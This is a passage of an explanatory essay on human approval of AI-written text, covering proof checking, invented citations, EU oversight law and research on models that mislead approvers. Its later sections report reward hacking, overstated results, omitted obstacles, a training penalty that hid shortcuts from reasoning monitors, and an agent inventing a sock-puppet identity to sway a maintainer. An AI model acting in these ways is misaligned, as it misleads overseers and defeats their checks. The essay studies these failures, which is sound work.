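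The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Somebody might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean includes 0 among them. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it, so somebody should notice the mistake.

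A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author means to prove something about all odd primes greater than 2 but writes "even" instead of "odd". No even prime is greater than 2, so any claim about all such primes is true. Lean will accept a proof, even though the theorem establishes nothing about odd primes.

Theorem statements can also be very hard to read. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of one important family of these groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved.

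Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorems, but a hurried reader could easily assume that it did.

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as trusting an authority. By his standard, he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Most people who use a theorem don't need to be that strict, though someone who understands the subject is more likely to notice a wrong statement.

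A checker mainly helps an approver by letting her read the statement instead of the whole proof. This would not have protected the purchasing manager. A computer could have confirmed the comparison's arithmetic, but she needed to know whether Alder's bill would be lower, and for that someone would still have had to include the minimum purchase in the calculation.

### Why so many known cases involve references

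Even journal editors can publish invented references. Retraction Watch's round-up *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* by the journal's two editors and its deputy editor. Of its 31 references, at least nine were to articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or author. The publisher retracted the editorial in November 2026, six months after publication, because the editors could not explain the errors. Invented references can be a sign of AI use, but nobody has established that the editors used AI.

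The same round-up reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers could check so many papers because software can search a catalogue for each cited title and flag any that are missing. A publisher or consulting firm could run a similar check before releasing anything.

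A reference to a real work that does not support the claim is much harder to detect. Deloitte cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title, and the journalist who enquired about it also objected that Carney argued against the kind of system Deloitte cited him to support. Deloitte called this second complaint "largely academic". A reviewer can check the title in a catalogue, but has to read both texts to judge whether Deloitte used the article fairly.

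These cases don't establish that most faults in approved text are invented references, because outsiders may discover some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose 100 documents contain an invented reference and another 100 omit something important. If outsiders discover half of the invented references and 2 per cent of the omissions, the public record will contain 50 cases of invention and two of omission. A company that relied on that record would concentrate on references and neglect omissions, even though both faults were equally common.

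The cases show that ordinary mistakes can get past several professionals, including some who had strong reasons to check. They don't show much about AI systems that pursue an aim. An invented book title serves no obvious purpose and can discredit the rest of the document, so error is by far the most likely explanation.

### What the law requires of approvers

A lawyer who signs an American federal court filing certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries into its contents, so she can't defend herself by saying that the AI system wrote it. According to UNC Law Library, one set of state court rules now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule is useful because it specifies a check that a person can carry out.

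Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. However, awareness alone may not achieve much, since warnings did little to protect people in several of the experiments on reviewing and slanted text.

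Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act. The law firm Steptoe says the amendments postpone the requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For AI systems in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is August 2028. An agent that compares carton suppliers would probably never count as high-risk.

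Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to write published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), they need not do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the guidelines as requiring a substantive review, and notes that the exception lapses if AI materially changes the text after sign-off.

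In effect, a publisher can leave out the label if somebody answers for the text. Readers may not lose much, since labels barely changed how persuasive people found AI messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. But a reader who sees no label has to trust that the review took place. If an EU government published a report like Deloitte's on its website today, the report would probably need either a label or a proper review. The manager's email to her finance director would need neither, because the labelling duty covers only text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read.

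### Whether the approver should take the blame

Two criticisms suggest that such laws expect too much of approvers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard. Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say.

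In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the pilots of an airliner that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and they lost control.

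Elish's argument does not fit the court cases very well, because the lawyers in Alabama had full control over what they filed and could have found the problem by typing the case names into a legal database. It fits better when a company gives someone hundreds of approval prompts a day and then blames her for approving the one she should have refused. A fair test is whether the approver had the time, documents and knowledge to find the fault.

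Green's criticism only partly applies to approved text. Most of the policies he studied concern algorithms that score people or recommend decisions about them, and an official often can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. Somebody who approves a report can check its sources and rewrite it, and the doctors who were offered AI drafts used that freedom constantly. But Green's demand for evidence seems right for text too, and a company could meet it by planting faults in drafts to see whether reviewers catch them.

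The best reason to keep a responsible person is that she then has a reason to check. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and looking them up takes an hour that costs the lawyer $300. There is a 5 per cent chance that one is invented, which would cause $10,000 of harm to everyone involved. The expected harm is $500, so the check is worth making. But if the lawyer bears only $2,000 of the harm herself, she expects to lose just $100 by skipping it. A $5,000 fine changes that:

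0.05 × ($2,000 + $5,000) = $350

Checking is now cheaper for her than skipping the check. But if only half of all invented citations were discovered, the fine would count for half as much, her expected loss would fall to $225, and she would go back to skipping the check. Penalties therefore work best on the faults that outsiders find most easily. A lawyer who fears a penalty may check her citations carefully but give no more thought to what the brief leaves out.

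When a person or company is responsible for a text, the people it harmed also have someone to seek a remedy from. DEWR could demand money from Deloitte because Deloitte had put its name to the report. An AI model has no money to repay and no licence to lose. Its developer has both, but can rarely tell whether a clause on page 31 matters to a particular customer.

Blame need not stop at the individual who clicked "approve". Deloitte paid as a firm, whereas in Alabama three lawyers were punished but their law firm was not. The purchasing manager had both contracts on her desk, so it would be reasonable to hold her partly responsible for the 15,000 unwanted cartons. But if her company had bought the agent so that she could handle three times as many suppliers, it had already decided roughly how much of each contract she would have time to read.

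## Tests of whether current models write misleading reports

The invented references in court filings and in Deloitte's report were almost certainly mistakes. But training can also give a model habits that get its text approved, and a model could in principle mislead an approver on purpose. In recent tests, models have overstated their results and left out things that went wrong. In a few cases, models have also deceived people to finish a task. There is much weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own and pursue them through misleading text.

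### Training on approval

The usual way to train a model on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, because asking a person every time would be too slow. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

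Raters can only reward what looks right to them. Suppose a model could answer hard questions in three styles, with these invented figures:

| Style | Answers that are correct | Approved when correct | Approved when wrong | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Confident | 70% | 95% | 65% | 86% |
| Cautious | 75% | 80% | 30% | 67.5% |

Training favours the confident style, which raters approve in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 86 per cent of cases. It is less accurate than the cautious style, and raters approve its wrong answers about twice as often. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training makes whatever scored well more common.

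Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small, now old models. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

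After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct. People approved wrong answers about 24 points more often in the reading task and 18 points more often in the programming task. Some of the reading model's arguments made false statements by inventing evidence, while others cited only the evidence that supported the answer, which is closer to an omission.

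The programming result partly reflects the reward Wen and colleagues chose. People who checked programs mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They say their own evidence is not comprehensive, since they reran only that experiment. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does, although the argument about what raters reward doesn't depend on those figures.

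A later experiment, reported in *RLHS* (2025), supports the argument in a setting close to the carton purchase. People used AI advisers in a simulated marketplace and rated them twice, once immediately and once after learning the outcome. At first, they were slightly more satisfied with an adviser trained on immediate ratings than with a second one trained on ratings that took simulated consequences into account. Their satisfaction with the first adviser then fell sharply, and they ended up worse off than with the second. The purchasing manager would likewise have rated the comparison highly when she read it and much lower when the invoice arrived.

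*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how RLHF changes the text a model writes. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In the marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more vague wording, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements). An approver who checked only for false statements would miss most of this. Of the four, unverified claims are the closest to overstatement, and paltering often misleads by omission.

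Neither experiment shows how strong the effect is in the latest commercial models, whose developers know about the problem and train against it. The remedy in *RLHS* is encouraging because it still trains on ratings and changes only their timing. But it is hard to apply to a two-page report whose consequences take a year to appear.

Software also grades much of the work that models do in training, for instance by running tests on their code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models on various coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated on quite different tasks that they had not trained on. One often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

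### Overstated results

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human-devised method that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

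If the human method had raised a test score by 20 points, these gains would be 3 points and 0.4 points. Describing either one as an improvement in a report would be literally true, though 0.4 points could easily be chance. Epoch AI could tell how small the gains were because it had the human method to compare them with. An approver who asks an agent to invent something new usually has nothing similar to compare the result with, and has to judge it largely from the agent's account.

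The models may have sincerely misjudged their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' human authors review what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers outright. One recurring problem was that the agents had a poor sense of what makes research good enough to publish. An agent with that weakness will overstate its results even if it is trying to be accurate.

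The reviewers were about as well prepared as reviewers can be. They had written the original papers on the same question, so they already had plenty of information that did not come from the agent. They reviewed only two papers and rejected both for lack of substance, so the study doesn't show how often such reviewers would catch a well-written exaggeration.

A company could reduce the harm from overstatement by choosing the measure of success before the agent starts. If the manager had told her agent to report only the change in the yearly bill, it would have had little opportunity to exaggerate. This works only when somebody knows in advance how to measure the result.

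### Obstacles that reports leave out

In November 2026, OpenAI published test results for two new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In simulated workplace tasks, the models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

The first result may matter more for an agent that acts directly, but the second matters more for an agent that needs human approval, because an approver can spot an improper action more easily than an omission. A company that chose its model by how rarely it misbehaves could end up with one whose reports give its approvers less information.

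Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a summary of three years of late deliveries, and the agent can't open the file for the second year. If the agent tells her, she can send the file again. If it averages the other two years without telling her, she will think the summary covers all three, even though every figure in it may be correct.

According to OpenAI, instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This helps companies because instructions are easy to add. It is also weak evidence that the omissions were not deliberate, since a model that was deliberately hiding obstacles would have less reason to start mentioning them when told to. But such a model might still report a missing file while hiding something else.

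The fix works for a kind of omission that somebody has already identified. An instruction to report anything that blocked the agent's work would not have helped the manager, because the agent that left out the minimum purchase in Alder's contract had met no obstacle, and nobody had identified the minimum purchase as something to mention.

### A penalty that made a model's reasoning look cleaner

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers, and sometimes approvers, read it to find out how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

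*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

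Somebody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. To see why the reasoning became less informative, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions contained a shortcut at the start, that this number rose by 26 per cent, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
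| Solutions with a shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut | 911 | 920 |
| Chance that one of these contains a shortcut anyway | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Over the course of training, the number of clean-looking solutions hardly changes, but each one becomes about four times as likely to contain a hidden shortcut. A reader who learned early in training to trust clean-looking reasoning would be wrong to trust it as much at the end.

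The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run after Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The model didn't need to intend this. Mentioning a shortcut lowered its reward, so training made mentions rarer, much as RLHF makes confident answers more common. The same could happen with human approval. If approvers send back every draft that admits a gap, and a developer trains the model on their decisions, the model may stop admitting gaps sooner than it stops leaving them. OpenAI's results don't establish whether similar training pressure led its models to leave out the obstacles.

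An approver can avoid adding to the pressure by treating problems the agent admits more leniently than problems she finds herself. She can also check the work directly. Google found the discrepancy by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning, and the logs in Shin's experiment likewise showed shortcuts that the models left out of their own accounts.

### Whether models mean to mislead

False statements, overstatements and omissions can come from error or habit. Shi and colleagues count steering as deliberate only if the model misled its reader in order to advance an objective. One way to look for this is to change what a model believes about its reader and see whether its behaviour changes.

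*Why do models task game* did something similar with DeepSeek v4 Pro, an openly available model. Task gaming means getting credit for a task without doing it properly. How readily the model did this depended on its beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing it, how capable the grader was, and whether it could earn points for partial success, so the behaviour is more than a fixed habit.

Models in the same research also kept working on a task after being told that it needed no further work, and overrode explicit instructions to undo their work. These behaviours are hard to explain as following instructions too literally. However, the models often misrepresented their work when their written reasoning contained no plan to deceive. Training could have taught them to cut corners under weak graders without giving them a plan, as a driver may slow down near speed cameras without thinking about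 it.

In the clearest known case of deliberate steering, an agent tested by the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a public software project. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent ran on Claude. When the project's maintainer blocked it, the agent set up a second identity that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent was trying to change an approver's decision by making him believe something false, since an invented supporter is hard to explain as a mistake or a habit of style.

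The agent's objective was apparently to complete the challenge its testers had set, so its behavior doesn't show that Claude has lasting aims of its own. But a gated agent also has an assigned task, and the approver's refusal may be the only thing that prevents it from finishing. It could therefore have a reason to mislead its approver even if it only wants to complete the task. However, the agent in this case was doing a cybersecurity exercise that encouraged it to break into things, and an agent that compares carton prices has had no such encouragement.

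*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more staged scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Sabotage and mislabelling are particularly relevant to approval, since a wrong label looks like a right one. Case studies like these show what models can do under some conditions, but not how often they do it in real work. Researchers looking for failures also naturally report the scenarios that produced them.

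Other tests have looked for hidden aims and mostly not found them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gave models realistic coding work in the software that Google's safety researchers use. The work included chances to tamper with safeguards, which a model just doing its job would have no reason to take. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

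Yudelson and Ivanov's result supports the same conclusion. Their two models learned to cheat and sought reward more than before, but they did not become egregiously misaligned, as models had in some earlier research on reward hacking. A model can apparently learn to game a grader without acquiring wider harmful aims, though its approver must still deal with the gaming.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens all these tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that this awareness has already affected some alignment test results. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found so much awareness that, it said, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in the publication Transformer).

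Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests, but recognises four in five of them as tests and always behaves well in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the remaining fifth, where the rate is 0.01/0.2 = 5 per cent. If the model treats ordinary work as real, 5 per cent is the better estimate of how often it misbehaves there. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a contrived scenario may play along with it and misbehave in ways it never would in ordinary work.

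### What developers conclude about the risk

AI companies publish assessments of whether their models could cause catastrophic harm. An agent that needs approval could cause such harm only through research results, advice or code that people accept. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate assessments of harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and loss of control.

Google found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but that people remained involved, and it found no significant acceleration of the development process as a whole. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

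These findings show that a model could do only limited harm through research that nobody reads, but they don't show how much the people involved would notice. In Anthropic's study, people who approved commands stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Google's engineers know their own code and have far more reason to care about it than the testers did, so they presumably catch more. Even so, an assessment that counts human involvement as a safeguard needs an estimate of how often those people catch problems.

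OpenAI relies more on monitoring its models. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company monitors everything Astra and similar models do in internal use, including their written reasoning, and must complete an alignment evaluation before that use begins. The monitoring is limited by how much the written reasoning reveals, and Transformer reports that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did. This and Astra's awareness of tests make both safeguards weaker than they were for its predecessors.

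A developer's models can also affect later models when the text they write is used as training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that AI-written training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Anthropic seems to regard training itself as a source of danger. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, the company paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models. Pausing sets a company back in a race with others, so it is better evidence of real concern than a statement would be.

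These assessments are about disasters. They don't cover a slanted supplier comparison that costs one company $49,000, or a slant that costs ten thousand companies a little each. A "low risk" rating in a developer's report therefore doesn't mean that the model's drafts need less checking.

### Whether gaming the grader leads to something worse

Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the habits that training rewards could soon become catastrophic. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that, in a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and people could not stop them.

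In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano argues that, as described above, training teaches a model to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. Models are learning to game the grading. While they are weak, this produces exaggerated reports, but a much more capable model could find that deceiving or disempowering its graders also leads to a high score. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

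Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judges current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). But he puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent risk "a not unreasonable estimate".

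The two views are compatible, because Hubinger's "low-risk" describes today's models and Christiano's warning is about the next three years. The evidence that risk is low today is that models trained to cheat did not become broadly harmful, that Gemini 4 Argon did not interfere with its monitoring when it had the chance, and that agents still did poorly at open-ended research. The monitoring result is considerably weaker evidence because of test awareness, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. Agents could also improve quickly at research, and fewer people would then be able to check their reports.

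Christiano's argument also has a gap. It depends on models going from learning particular tricks that earn a high score to wanting the score and planning to get it. DeepSeek v4 Pro's sensitivity to its grader is a step in that direction, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models were far from the point where this would be dangerous. Nobody has yet measured how such traits grow as training continues.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works on the largest models, a developer could use it to find out whether its model's reports omit obstacles because graders give lower scores to bad news, and could then change the grading.

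Better grading would also change which faults reach an approver. If developers train a model until its graders can find nothing wrong, the remaining faults will be those the graders missed. An approver who reads a draft much as the graders did will tend to miss them too, however rare they have become.
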